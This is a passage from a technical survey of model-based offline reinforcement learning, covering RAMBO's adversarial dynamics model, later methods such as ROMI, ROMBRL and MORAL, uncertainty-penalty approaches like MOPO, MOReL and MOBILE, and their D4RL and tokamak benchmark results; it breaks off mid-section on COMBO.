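An algorithm can approximate the maximin problem by alternating small gradient steps, first improving the policy against the current model, then changing the model to lower that policy's return while still fitting the data. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, RAMBO (Robust Adversarial Model-Based Offline reinforcement learning). RAMBO beat its competitors at the time on a standard set of locomotion tasks, but the setting that controls its pessimism turned out to be hard to use. Two later algorithms, ROMI and ROMBRL, keep the adversarial model but train it differently.

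RAMBO's alternating training comes from robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains in a simulator while a second agent applies disturbances, such as pushes to a simulated robot. In RAMBO, the dynamics model takes the second agent's place as the adversary.

### From a constraint to a loss function

CPPO's adversary has a fixed budget $\xi$ for departing from the maximum-likelihood model, written $\hat{T}$ here. A standard technique called Lagrangian relaxation replaces this hard limit with a price $\mu$ on each departure. If the adversary's model $T_\phi$ is a neural network with parameters $\phi$, and $J_\phi(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in that network, the adversary's problem becomes

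$$\max_{\mu \ge 0}\, \min_{\phi}\; J_{\phi}(\pi) + \mu\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat{T}, T_{\phi})^2\big] - \xi\Big).$$

In the exact version, the price rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while there is room to spare. Rigter and colleagues found that a fixed price worked well with little tuning. They also moved the weight from the distance to the return, which changes only the scale, and replaced the distance with the usual fitting loss. This gives RAMBO's loss for the model,

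$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \lambda J_{\phi}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\big[\log T_{\phi}(s', r \mid s, a)\big].$$

The model predicts rewards as well as next states. With $\lambda = 0$, training is ordinary maximum likelihood, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the model more pessimistic. Since $\lambda$ multiplies the return, it corresponds to $1/\mu$, so a small $\lambda$ means a heavy penalty for contradicting the data. The usual setting is 0.0003.

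Fixing $\lambda$, the trade-off between lowering the return and fitting the data, means that the size of the set is no longer chosen directly. The adversary departs from the data wherever the drop in return outweighs the worse fit, so the same $\lambda$ can allow large departures in one environment and tiny ones in another. CPPO's guarantee applies to an exact solution over a set that contains the true model, so it doesn't carry over to the policy RAMBO produces.

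### The model gradient

To lower $J_\phi(\pi)$, the algorithm needs its derivative with respect to the model's parameters. This looks difficult because a change in one prediction affects which states the policy reaches many steps later. Policy gradient methods have the same difficulty with a policy's parameters. They deal with it by sampling actions and making an action more likely if it turned out better than average. Rigter and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for a model:

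$$\nabla_{\phi} J_{\phi}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)\, \nabla_{\phi} \log T_{\phi}(s', r \mid s, a)\Big].$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model and the outcomes that the model predicts there. The term in round brackets measures how much better a sampled outcome is than the average outcome of that action. A descent step makes better-than-average outcomes less likely and worse-than-average outcomes more likely, which gradually lowers the policy's expected return in the model.

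Formally, the model is a policy in an enlarged decision problem, where the state is the pair $(s,a)$ and the action is the choice of the next state and reward. The values $V$ and $Q$ come from the critic, the value estimate that the agent already learns, so the adversary needs no network besides the model. The adversary is therefore at most as good as the critic at identifying bad states.

### The training loop

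RAMBO begins by fitting seven neural networks to the dataset by maximum likelihood and keeping the five that predict best on 1,000 held-out transitions. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. Every iteration then has three steps:

1. The current policy generates rollouts of two or five steps, starting from recorded states. Each rollout uses one of the five networks, picked at random.
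2. The agent makes 1,000 gradient updates to its policy and critic with a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic. Half of each batch consists of recorded transitions and half of imagined ones.
3. The model makes 1,000 gradient updates on $\mathcal{L}(\phi)$. Each update uses 256 recorded transitions for the fitting term and 256 newly imagined ones for the return term.

A run has 2,000 iterations and took 24 to 30 hours on half of a modest graphics processor.

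### Why the adversary acts mostly where data are missing

The fitting term covers only recorded state-action pairs, while the return term covers every pair that the policy visits. Suppose that an action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad one, and that the good state followed in a fraction $\hat{p}$ of the records. Let $\Delta$ be the gain in return from reaching the good state instead of the bad one. As before, $d^{\pi}$ is the policy's share of time at this pair and $d^{D}$ is the pair's share of the data. If the model could set $p$ without affecting any other prediction, the relevant part of the loss would be

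$$\lambda\, d^{\pi} \Delta\, p \;-\; d^{D}\big[\hat{p} \ln p + (1-\hat{p}) \ln(1-p)\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{p} - p = \lambda\, \Delta\, p(1-p)\, \frac{d^{\pi}}{d^{D}}.$$

For small shifts, the prediction therefore moves in proportion to the ratio that defines the concentrability coefficient, much as CPPO's adversary divides its budget. With $\lambda = 0.0003$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\hat{p} = 0.5$, the shift is less than 0.0001 if the policy visits the pair as often as the data do, and about 0.07 if it visits the pair a thousand times as often. If the data never contain the pair, the fitting term disappears and $p$ falls to zero.

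A real network shares parameters between predictions, so the separation is less clean, but Rigter and colleagues showed it working in a small example. The state is a single number that equals the reward, and actions range from −1 to 1. The dataset contains only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, of which 0.3 is best. An ordinary fitted model extrapolates the trend, and an agent trained in it picks close to 1. After 15 iterations of RAMBO with $\lambda = 0.03$, the model still fits the recorded range but predicts low states outside it, and the agent picks roughly 0.3.

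In this example, the agent at first overvalues unfamiliar actions, and the adversary gradually removes the excess. In a second small problem, where the data form several separate clusters of actions, this gradual onset of pessimism helped the agent avoid settling on a mediocre cluster. RAMBO averaged 1.49 over 20 runs, close to the best cluster's mean reward of 1.5. COMBO, a model-based method that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions from the start, averaged 1.41.

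### What RAMBO scored

The main test was D4RL, a collection of offline datasets with a scoring scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Its locomotion part has four datasets for each of three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D). The four datasets contain data from a random policy, data from a half-trained "medium" policy, all the data collected while training that policy ("medium-replay"), and a mixture of medium and expert behaviour ("medium-expert").

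RAMBO's total over the 12 datasets was 826.2. The next best were MOReL with 773.0, COMBO with 769.7 and the model-free method CQL with 767.4. But for each dataset, Rigter and colleagues ran three settings and reported the one that did best in the true environment. This was common practice, but an agent with only a fixed dataset can't do it. They therefore also tested a version in which the setting is chosen offline, based on low and stable value estimates. That version scored 785.5 with a standard deviation of 40, so its 12.5-point lead over MOReL could easily be due to chance.

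Without adversarial updates the total was 694.4. The difference of 132 points overstates what the adversary contributes, because only the higher total takes the best of three settings on each dataset. One of those settings had $\lambda = 0$, and it was the best on four of the 12 datasets. A fairer comparison uses five-step rollouts throughout and changes only $\lambda$. Adding up the individual scores gives the following totals.

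| Robot (four datasets each) | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.0003$ |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 273.1 | 278.4 |
| Hopper | 176.9 | 290.9 |
| Walker2D | 234.2 | 170.8 |
| Total | 684.2 | 740.1 |

In this comparison, the adversary adds about 56 points. It helps a lot on Hopper, makes almost no difference on HalfCheetah, and seems to hurt on Walker2D. Some of the Walker2D deficit may be due to chance, since scores on its medium-expert dataset had standard deviations of 50 points or more across runs.

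RAMBO was also weak on expert-heavy data, scoring a total of 245.3 on the three medium-expert datasets, against 307.0 for CQL. Rigter and colleagues consider this less of a concern because imitating the best 10% of recorded trajectories beats offline reinforcement learning on such data.

RAMBO did poorly on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. Its total over six datasets was 67.0, while IQL, a model-free method, reached 378.0. MOReL and MOPO scored zero on all six. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained in learned models are too aggressive and run into walls. The adversary did little to prevent that, since on three of the four datasets where RAMBO scored above zero, its best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which turns the adversary off.

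### The trouble with $\lambda$

In March 2026, *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* tested RAMBO on nine D4RL datasets with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.0003, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1. Up to 0.005, value estimates and scores barely changed. At 0.05 and 0.1, the value estimates diverged to very negative numbers and performance collapsed. The gradient of the adversarial term exploded on two of the nine datasets at 0.05 and on seven at 0.1. Rigter and colleagues had already warned that a high $\lambda$ makes training unstable, and that a very low $\lambda$ has no effect because the model changes too slowly.

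The finding about small values doesn't fit well with the original results. In Rigter and colleagues' runs, raising the value from 0 to 0.0003 increased the score on Hopper's medium-replay dataset from 36.7 to 93.5. The 2026 tests used a different implementation and trained for one million steps, which might explain the difference. If the 2026 tests are more reliable, RAMBO at its usual setting is close to an ordinary model-based method, and most of its performance comes from other features such as the short rollouts and the recorded data in every batch. The sweep also tested nothing between 0.005 and 0.05, so it may have missed a useful range. The two small examples in the original work used 0.03, which falls in that gap.

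The calculation above suggests why $\lambda$ is a poor control. Whatever the value of $\lambda$, the fitting term does not directly limit the adversary where there are no data. In CPPO's analysis rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no model can push a return below 0, but a neural critic's estimates have no such lower bound. The critic can give lower and lower values to stranger and stranger states, and the model gradient moves predictions towards those states. The agent then trains on the predictions, which lowers the critic's estimates further. A smaller $\lambda$ slows this process but does not necessarily stop it at a sensible point, so the degree of pessimism depends partly on when training ends.

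### ROMI and the search over nearby next states

The same 2026 work proposes a replacement called ROMI, which limits how far the adversary can move each prediction. ROMI defines the set of models with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. This distance is larger when probability moves farther, whereas total variation is the same whether 1% of the probability moves to a neighbouring state or to the worst state in the environment.

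This choice makes it possible to replace a search over models with a search over states:

$$\min_{T:\; W(\hat{T}, T) \le \xi} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[V(s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{T}}\Big[\min_{\tilde{s}:\; \|\tilde{s} - s'\| \le \xi} V(\tilde{s})\Big].$$

The right-hand side is easy to approximate. ROMI makes ten copies of a recorded next state, adds random noise of scale $\xi$ to each, and uses the lowest value among them. A larger $\xi$ widens the search and increases pessimism.

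The equality isn't quite right, because the Wasserstein constraint limits the average movement of the next states, while the right-hand side limits the movement of each one. Suppose two next states are equally likely and both have value 10, and the value drops to 0 at a distance of $2\xi$ from one of them. A search within $\xi$ of each state finds no value below 10. A model that moves one state by $2\xi$ and leaves the other alone satisfies the average limit, and its expected value is 5. ROMI's target is therefore less pessimistic than the worst case over the set it starts from. The algorithm is unaffected because it uses only the right-hand side.

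Next, the model has to learn to predict states with these low values. ROMI measures its error by

$$\mathcal{L}_{V}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}' \sim T_{\phi}}\big[V(\hat{s}')\big] - \min_{i \le 10} V(\tilde{s}'_i)\Big)^2,$$

where the $\tilde{s}'_i$ are the noisy copies. This reverses RAMBO's approach. RAMBO keeps its predictions accurate on recorded pairs and makes them worse elsewhere. ROMI makes them mildly pessimistic on recorded pairs and relies on the network to carry that pessimism over to unfamiliar ones.

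A model trained on $\mathcal{L}_V$ alone could predict a state that has the right value but is otherwise nothing like the true next state, and a rollout would then continue from that state. ROMI avoids this with adaptive weighting. The dynamics model learns only by maximum likelihood on real transitions, but a second network gives each transition a weight between 0.5 and 2. After each update to the dynamics model, the algorithm computes how the weights affected $\mathcal{L}_V$ through that update and adjusts the weights to reduce $\mathcal{L}_V$. Transitions that move the model towards the pessimistic target gain weight. For example, if two transitions were nearly identical except that one had a good outcome and the other a bad one, weighting them 0.5 and 2 respectively would raise the predicted probability of the bad outcome from 50% to 80%.

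The narrow range of weights probably explains much of ROMI's stability, since the model always learns from real transitions. It also limits how pessimistic ROMI can be. If the environment is deterministic and the network is flexible enough to fit every transition, reweighting changes nothing. In practice, though, raising $\xi$ from 0.01 to 10 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset gradually lowered the value estimates, and even the largest setting caused no collapse. On two medium-replay datasets, removing the weighting increased multi-step prediction errors and reduced the scores.

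ROMI's theory gives weaker assurance than these experiments do. One result bounds its value estimates from above and below, but the proof defines the "true" Q-function using the maximum-likelihood model. The bound therefore doesn't rule out overestimates caused by that model's errors, which pessimism is supposed to guard against.

The reported totals are much better than RAMBO's. NeoRL, the second benchmark in the table, uses data from more cautious policies, so it covers fewer situations.

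| Benchmark | RAMBO | ROMI | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 804.1 | 953.5 | 927.5 (Count-MORL) |
| NeoRL, 9 datasets | 382.8 | 472.2 | 466.3 (CQL) |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | 94.6 | 186.5 | 173.4 (MOBILE) |

ROMI matched or beat RAMBO on every locomotion dataset and took about a quarter more computing time. But its $\xi$ was chosen for each dataset by comparing the final scores of four values, so these results depend on access to the true environment, as RAMBO's 826.2 did. ROMI's lead over MOBILE, a method that penalizes uncertain predictions, also depends on training time. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* stopped every method after one million steps, while MOBILE's original results used three million. On the nine locomotion datasets other than the random ones, ROMI averages 95.7 and MOBILE's published average is 95.9.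 On AntMaze, ROMI scores twice as high as RAMBO but half as high as IQL.

### ROMBRL and the policy as leader

Chen and colleagues focus on a different weakness, RAMBO's alternation between policy and model updates. When RAMBO updates the policy, it treats the model as fixed, although the model will change in response. ROMBRL instead treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy, as leader, moves first and takes into account the best response of the adversarial model, the follower.

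Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\phi^*(\theta)$ for the model that responds to them. The quantity to maximize is $J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, which depends on $\theta$ both directly and through the model. The follower minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi, \mu) = J(\theta, \phi) + \mu\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat{T}\,\|\,T_{\phi})\big] - \epsilon\Big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\mu$ is again the price of departing from the data. With $\mu$ fixed, the chain rule gives the policy's update direction as

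$$\nabla_{\theta} J \;-\; \big(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} \mathcal{L}\big)^{\top} \big(\nabla^2_{\phi} \mathcal{L}\big)^{-1} \nabla_{\phi} J.$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, the two matrices describe how the model's best response shifts when the policy changes, and $\nabla_\phi J$ describes how that shift affects the return. ROMBRL's full version also adjusts $\mu$ during training, as exact Lagrangian relaxation does, and the correction accounts for that adjustment. The designer can therefore choose the set's size directly through $\epsilon$, which RAMBO's fixed $\lambda$ doesn't allow.

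The correction requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each parameter of the model. Chen and colleagues approximate the second derivatives by products of first derivatives, which gives the matrix a structure that makes it easier to invert. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They cite a convergence theorem for games of this type, but it guarantees convergence only to a local equilibrium, and only when training starts near one. Their own performance bound assumes a policy that solves the maximin problem exactly.

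In the full version, the correction also disappears once the model is the worst one in the set. A small policy change can then move the model only along the edge of the set. Since the return is already at its minimum there, this move leaves it unchanged to first order. So ROMBRL has the same goal as an exact version of the alternating scheme, and any benefit of the correction must come earlier in training, before the model reaches the worst case.

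An ablation on a single dataset, Walker2D medium, compared three update rules. Plain alternation did worst, the correction with a fixed $\mu$ did slightly better, and the full version did much better. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy update has to account for how the constraint will respond. But the full version is also the only one that adjusts $\mu$, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accounting for that response from the effect of a well-chosen $\mu$. Given the trouble with $\lambda$ in RAMBO, the choice of $\mu$ may well explain much of the gain.

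### Tests with noise and on tokamak control

Chen and colleagues mainly tested whether policies keep working when the environment differs from the training data. They ran them on the 12 D4RL locomotion tasks, adding noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the state change at every step. ROMBRL came first on seven tasks and second on four.

| Average score | ROMBRL | MOBILE | CQL | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
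| 9 tasks, no noise | 92.8 | 95.9 | 80.4 | 82.7 |
| The same 9 tasks, 5% noise | 93.4 | 85.3 | 77.5 | 66.0 |
| All 12 tasks, 5% noise | 77.7 | 70.7 | 60.7 | 55.8 |

ROMBRL scores slightly below MOBILE without noise and clearly above it with noise. The exact size of the other methods' drops is less certain, because Chen and colleagues took the noiseless scores for those methods from a public code library, so part of each drop could reflect differences between two sets of runs. RAMBO's drop is concentrated on Walker2D, where it scored 13.7 on the medium dataset and 19.5 on medium-expert.

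These tests measure protection against a change in the environment itself rather than against gaps in the data. More recordings from the noiseless environment would not reveal the noise. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend matching $\epsilon$ to the expected size of the disturbance. Used this way, $\epsilon$ resembles the distance a designer chooses in a traditional robust MDP, and it need not shrink as the dataset grows.

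The second set of tests involved tokamaks, devices that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields to produce nuclear fusion. In each test, the policy had to steer the plasma so that its rotation, its density or a measure of its pressure called $\beta_N$ followed a target taken from a past experiment. The environment was a set of neural networks trained on records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, and the offline dataset had 111,305 transitions. Scores are negative tracking errors, so values closer to zero are better.

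ROMBRL averaged −47.1, ahead of CQL at −68.3, COMBO at −73.6, MOBILE at −155.5 and RAMBO at −167.6. It came first on density and rotation, and second on $\beta_N$ behind EDAC, a model-free method. RAMBO's average mostly reflects the rotation task, where it scored −300.3 with a standard deviation of 260.5 over three runs. Since CQL and EDAC also did better than RAMBO and MOBILE on average, using a learned model seems to have hurt most of the methods that did so on these tasks, none of which involved controlling a real tokamak.

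### Choosing among many fitted models

An adversary can also work without retraining the model. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation*, fitted 100 models by maximum likelihood and left them unchanged. At each imagined step, their algorithm MORAL draws ten candidate next states from these models and continues from the one with the second-lowest value. It also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. The second-lowest of ten random draws lies on average near the 18th percentile, so this choice is less pessimistic than the worst case. Picking the lowest gave worse results in their tests on expert data.

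With the same settings on every dataset, MORAL averaged 80.0 on the 12 locomotion datasets and RAMBO averaged 68.9, although RAMBO scored higher on three of them. Removing the penalty lowered MORAL's average to 72.7, and removing the adversarial choice lowered it to 32.7. MORAL's adversary can only choose states that some fitted model predicted, so it can't diverge as RAMBO's can, but it also offers no protection where all 100 models have the same error.

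## Penalizing uncertain predictions instead of searching for the worst model

MORAL combines an adversary with an uncertainty penalty, but a larger family of algorithms uses the penalty alone. These algorithms fit several models once, estimate how unreliable each simulated step is, and lower its reward accordingly. Any standard reinforcement learning method can then train the policy. No adversarial model changes during training, so none can diverge as RAMBO's did, and a single number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best of these algorithms now score well above RAMBO on the standard locomotion datasets. Their weakness is the uncertainty estimate, because neural networks indicate only roughly where their predictions are wrong.

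### Subtracting a penalty or ending the rollout

Two algorithms from 2020 set the pattern. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, trains the policy on the reward

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the model's predicted reward and $u$ is an estimate of the model's error at that state-action pair. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, uses a threshold. It fits an ensemble, meaning several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Where their predictions disagree by more than the threshold, the imagined agent moves to a halting state with a large negative reward and stays there.

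*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) explains how this difference affects the length of rollouts. MOReL never bootstraps from the value of an unreliable state, so its rollouts can run for up to 500 steps even though errors accumulate. MOPO's penalty is milder and the agent still bootstraps from uncertain states, so its rollouts typically stop after one to five steps.

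In the running example, a natural penalty is $\lambda/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tries. The penalized values are $0.50 - 0.032\lambda$ for A, $0.60 - 0.10\lambda$ for B and $0.75 - 0.50\lambda$ for C. The agent picks C if $\lambda$ is below 0.375, B if $\lambda$ is between 0.375 and about 1.46, and A if $\lambda$ is higher. At $\lambda = 1$ the penalized values are the lower ends of the three intervals, so the penalty gives the same values as the worst case. MOReL's rule would compare $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a threshold. Any threshold between 0.10 and 0.50 excludes C and leaves B with its full average of 0.60, because the rule deducts nothing for uncertainty below the threshold.

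### Pessimistic value iteration

The version of this idea with the clearest proofs is pessimistic value iteration, which Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, developed for episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it does the following:

1. It estimates from the data the expected reward plus the value of the next state, for every state and action. Write $\hat{B}_h(s,a)$ for this estimate.
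2. It subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$.
3. It cuts the result off at 0 from below and at $H-h+1$, the largest return still possible, from above.
4. It picks the action with the highest result in each state, and uses that result as the state's value at the next round.

The penalty has to satisfy one condition. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of $\hat{B}_h(s,a)$ must be at most $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ for every state, action and step. Jin and colleagues then bound the loss against the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by

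$$2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

As in the proof for CPPO, the learned policy's uncertainty does not appear in the bound, because no estimate is too high after subtracting the penalty. Each estimate is too low by at most $2\Gamma_h$, and these errors add up along the optimal policy's path. In the running example with $\lambda = 1$, the same reasoning bounds the loss against A by $2 \times 0.032 = 0.064$, which matches the bound from the intervals.

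A greedy policy tends to select overestimated actions because the policy and the estimation errors both come from the same dataset. Jin and colleagues call this "spurious correlation", and the penalty removes the loss it causes. The remaining loss comes from uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, and they prove that in one class of problems no algorithm can do much better.

That class is the linear MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$. The penalty there is

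$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top} \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_{\tau=1}^{K} \phi(s_h^{\tau},a_h^{\tau})\,\phi(s_h^{\tau},a_h^{\tau})^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over the $K$ recorded trajectories. The square root is small if the data contain many pairs with similar features. If every action has a feature of its own, it equals $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, almost the same penalty as in the running example. When the data cover the optimal policy's path, the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. It also grows with the number of features and the square of the horizon, and only these factors separate it from the best rate that any method could achieve.

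This has two practical advantages over CPPO. All the computation is ordinary linear regression, with one fit per step, whereas nobody can solve CPPO's maximin problem at scale. The data also don't have to be independent draws. Whoever collected them may have changed policy in response to earlier results, which is closer to how most real data are collected. Researchers had already used the same formula with the opposite sign, as a bonus that encourages an agent to try unfamiliar actions when it can still explore. However, the features must be known in advance. For a neural network that learns its own features, no formula for $\Gamma_h$ provably satisfies the condition.

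### Why a penalty gives a lower bound on the worst case

Suppose that at each state-action pair, the true next-state distribution lies within total variation $u(s,a)$ of the fitted model $\hat{T}$. An adversary bound by this limit can move at most a share $u$ of the probability. It does the most harm by taking that share from the best next states and giving it to the worst one. If the values of all states span a range $R$ from lowest to highest, then

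$$\min_{p:\; \mathrm{TV}(p,\hat{T}) \le u} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}[V(s')] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{T}}[V(s')] - u R.$$

This set of models is rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation applies. With rewards between 0 and 1, $R$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent can therefore skip the search for the worst model and plan in $\hat{T}$ with the reward

$$r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, u(s,a).$$

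The resulting value of any policy is at most its worst-case return over the set, which is at most its true return. The formula is MOPO's with $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. CPPO's argument then applies, so the loss against any comparator is at most twice the discounted penalty the comparator would collect in the fitted model. In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues describe both MOPO and MOReL as methods that optimize a lower bound of this kind, assuming access to an "oracle" that bounds the model's error at every state-action pair.

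The penalty is usually more pessimistic than the worst case it replaces. Suppose the model gives probability 1 to a next state worth 60, values run from 0 to 100, and $u = 0.1$. The adversary can move 10% of the probability to a state worth 0, which lowers the expected value to 54. The penalty subtracts 10% of the whole range, which gives 50. The penalties also become very large over long horizons. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 99, so an uncertainty of just 0.01 cancels nearly all of the maximum reward for a step. Practitioners therefore tune $\lambda$ by its results, but the guarantee doesn't cover a $\lambda$ chosen this way.

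MOReL corresponds to a cruder set of models. Where the ensemble members agree, the set contains only the fitted model's prediction, and where they disagree, it allows any outcome. Ni and colleagues prove a similar result for model-free methods that bootstrap only from actions in the dataset. If such a method converges, it has solved a robust MDP in which every action missing from the data leads to the lowest possible reward forever.

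### Where penalties and worst cases come apart

The derivation above limits the error of each prediction separately, while CPPO limits the average error over the dataset. The penalty can therefore be too large when a policy passes through many uncertain pairs. In the earlier example of 100 equally common pairs, a penalty that covers every model in CPPO's set must allow for a complete shift at each pair, but an adversary that shifts all 100 predictions equally can shift each by only 0.1. For a policy that visits the pairs equally often, the total penalty is ten times the largest reduction in value that CPPO's adversary could cause.

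Counting records at each pair can give a tighter estimate than this, as it does in the running example. But adding up separate penalties still penalizes errors that couldn't all occur together. If two actions depend on the same unknown quantity, and one is good exactly when the other is bad, the penalty lowers the value of both.

Another difference appears when one asks which adversary an ordinary penalty corresponds to. Ni and colleagues answer this with the soft robust MDP, following work by Zhang, Hu and Li from 2024. In this problem the adversary may choose any model but pays a price $\alpha$ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model $P$. At a single state-action pair, its problem has an exact solution:

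$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{p}[V] + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, P) \;=\; -\alpha \ln \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{-V/\alpha}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{P}[V] - \frac{1}{2\alpha} \mathrm{Var}_{P}[V].$$

A soft adversary is nearly equivalent to subtracting a penalty proportional to the variance of the next state's value. The approximation is good when $\alpha$ is large. For an action equally likely to lead to a state worth 100 or a state worth 0, the exact value at $\alpha = 100$ is 38.0 and the approximation gives 37.5. At $\alpha = 25$, the exact value is 16.9 and the approximation gives 0.

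However, the soft robust adversary has little to do with missing data. RAMBO's adversary is penalized for departures only at recorded pairs, so it departs most where records are scarce. The soft robust adversary is penalized at the same rate wherever the policy goes, and the number of records doesn't enter the formula. The action in this example loses about 12 points at $\alpha = 100$ whether the dataset contains it ten times or a million times, because the variance in the formula comes from randomness in the environment, which more data won't reduce.

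Ni and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In practice an ensemble replaces $P$, and its total variance combines the randomness that each model predicts with the disagreement between models. Only the disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. They note that researchers have interpreted MOPO's penalty as measuring randomness and the penalty of a later algorithm, MOBILE, as measuring disagreement. An agent with the first kind of penalty avoids actions with random outcomes even when it knows the probabilities precisely. That may suit someone who dislikes risk, but it's a poor remedy for a lack of data, and it can lower the expected return the agent is supposed to maximize.

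### Measuring disagreement in values

The bound $uR$ penalizes each error as if it had the worst possible consequence, although many errors have none. Two models might disagree about how far a walking robot has travelled, which hardly affects its future reward, or about whether it is falling over, which matters much more. MOBILE (Sun et al., 2023) therefore converts the models' predictions into values before measuring how much they disagree.

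For each model $i$ in the ensemble, let $q_i$ be the average value of the next states that it predicts. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adopt MOBILE's idea and train the Q-function towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathrm{mean}_i(q_i) - \lambda\, \mathrm{std}_i(q_i).$$

If five models predict different next states that are all worth 60, the penalty is zero. If the states are instead worth 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, the standard deviation is about 7.1, and a penalty with $\lambda = 1.5$ lowers the target by about 10.6.

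Setting $\lambda = 2$ always puts the target at or below the one from the least favourable model, because none of five numbers can lie more than two standard deviations below their average. For normally distributed values, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Fang and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ separately for 12 datasets and chose 0.5 for six and a value above 2 for only one. On those six, their algorithm worked best with much less pessimism than planning for the worst of the five models would involve.

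Fang and colleagues also give some evidence that the choice of uncertainty measure matters. They reran EMPO, an earlier algorithm that penalizes the spread of predicted states rather than values. It averaged 35.3 on the 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 80.8 for their own method. They called EMPO's originally reported scores "severely questionable". The two methods differ in other ways, so the penalty may explain only part of the gap.

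### Worst cases over sets of action values

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) derives a penalty from a worst case. Its model-free algorithm, ERSAC, keeps a set of plausible lists of action values for each state, with one number per action, and trains the policy against the least favourable list.

The shape of the set makes a difference. SAC-N, an earlier method, trains $N$ Q-networks and uses the lowest value that any of them gives to each action. Chenreddy and Delage prove that this is the same as a worst case over a box, in which every action can have its lowest value at once. They propose an ellipsoid instead, centred on the average list $\mu$ and shaped by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the lists. For a policy that takes actions with probabilities $\pi$, the lowest value in the ellipsoid works out to

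$$\pi^{\top}\mu - \Upsilon \sqrt{\pi^{\top} \Sigma\, \pi},$$

where $\Upsilon$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. This is a mean minus a penalty, with $\Upsilon$ in the role of $\lambda$. For sets of this shape, penalizing uncertainty and planning for the worst case are the same thing.

In the running example, suppose $\Upsilon = 1$ and each action has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, with no correlation between actions. With the ellipsoid, a policy that takes B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time has a value of $0.615 - \sqrt{0.09^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.512$. With the box, its value is $0.615 - 0.09 - 0.05 = 0.475$. The analysis of CPPO gave the same two values for a shared budget and separate intervals, respectively. The ellipsoid rewards hedging between actions because it assumes that they are unlikely to all be overrated together. This fits Chenreddy and Delage's observation that policies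 trained with the box became deterministic earlier and often settled on worse actions.

They tested the sets on small problems with datasets of different sizes. In the table, a random policy scores about 0 and a good reference policy about 100. The ellipsoid covers 90% of the sampled lists.

| Problem and dataset | Box (SAC-N) | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 transitions per state | 47 | 60 |
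| RiverSwim, 1,000 transitions per state | 99 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 transitions | 98 | 104 |
| CartPole, 1,000 transitions | 76 | 79 |

The ellipsoid helps most when data are scarce, and the choice of shape matters little when data are plentiful. On RiverSwim's smallest datasets, an ellipsoid that covered all the sampled lists scored only 55, so leaving out the most extreme ones seems to help. ERSAC needs a short list of possible actions, so the version tested here doesn't apply directly to robots with continuous controls, where most of the other algorithms are compared.

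### Lowering values without estimating uncertainty

COMBO avoids the uncertainty estimate. Yu and colleagues add a term to the Q-function's training loss that pushes values down on state-action pairs from imagined rollouts and up on pairs from the dataset:

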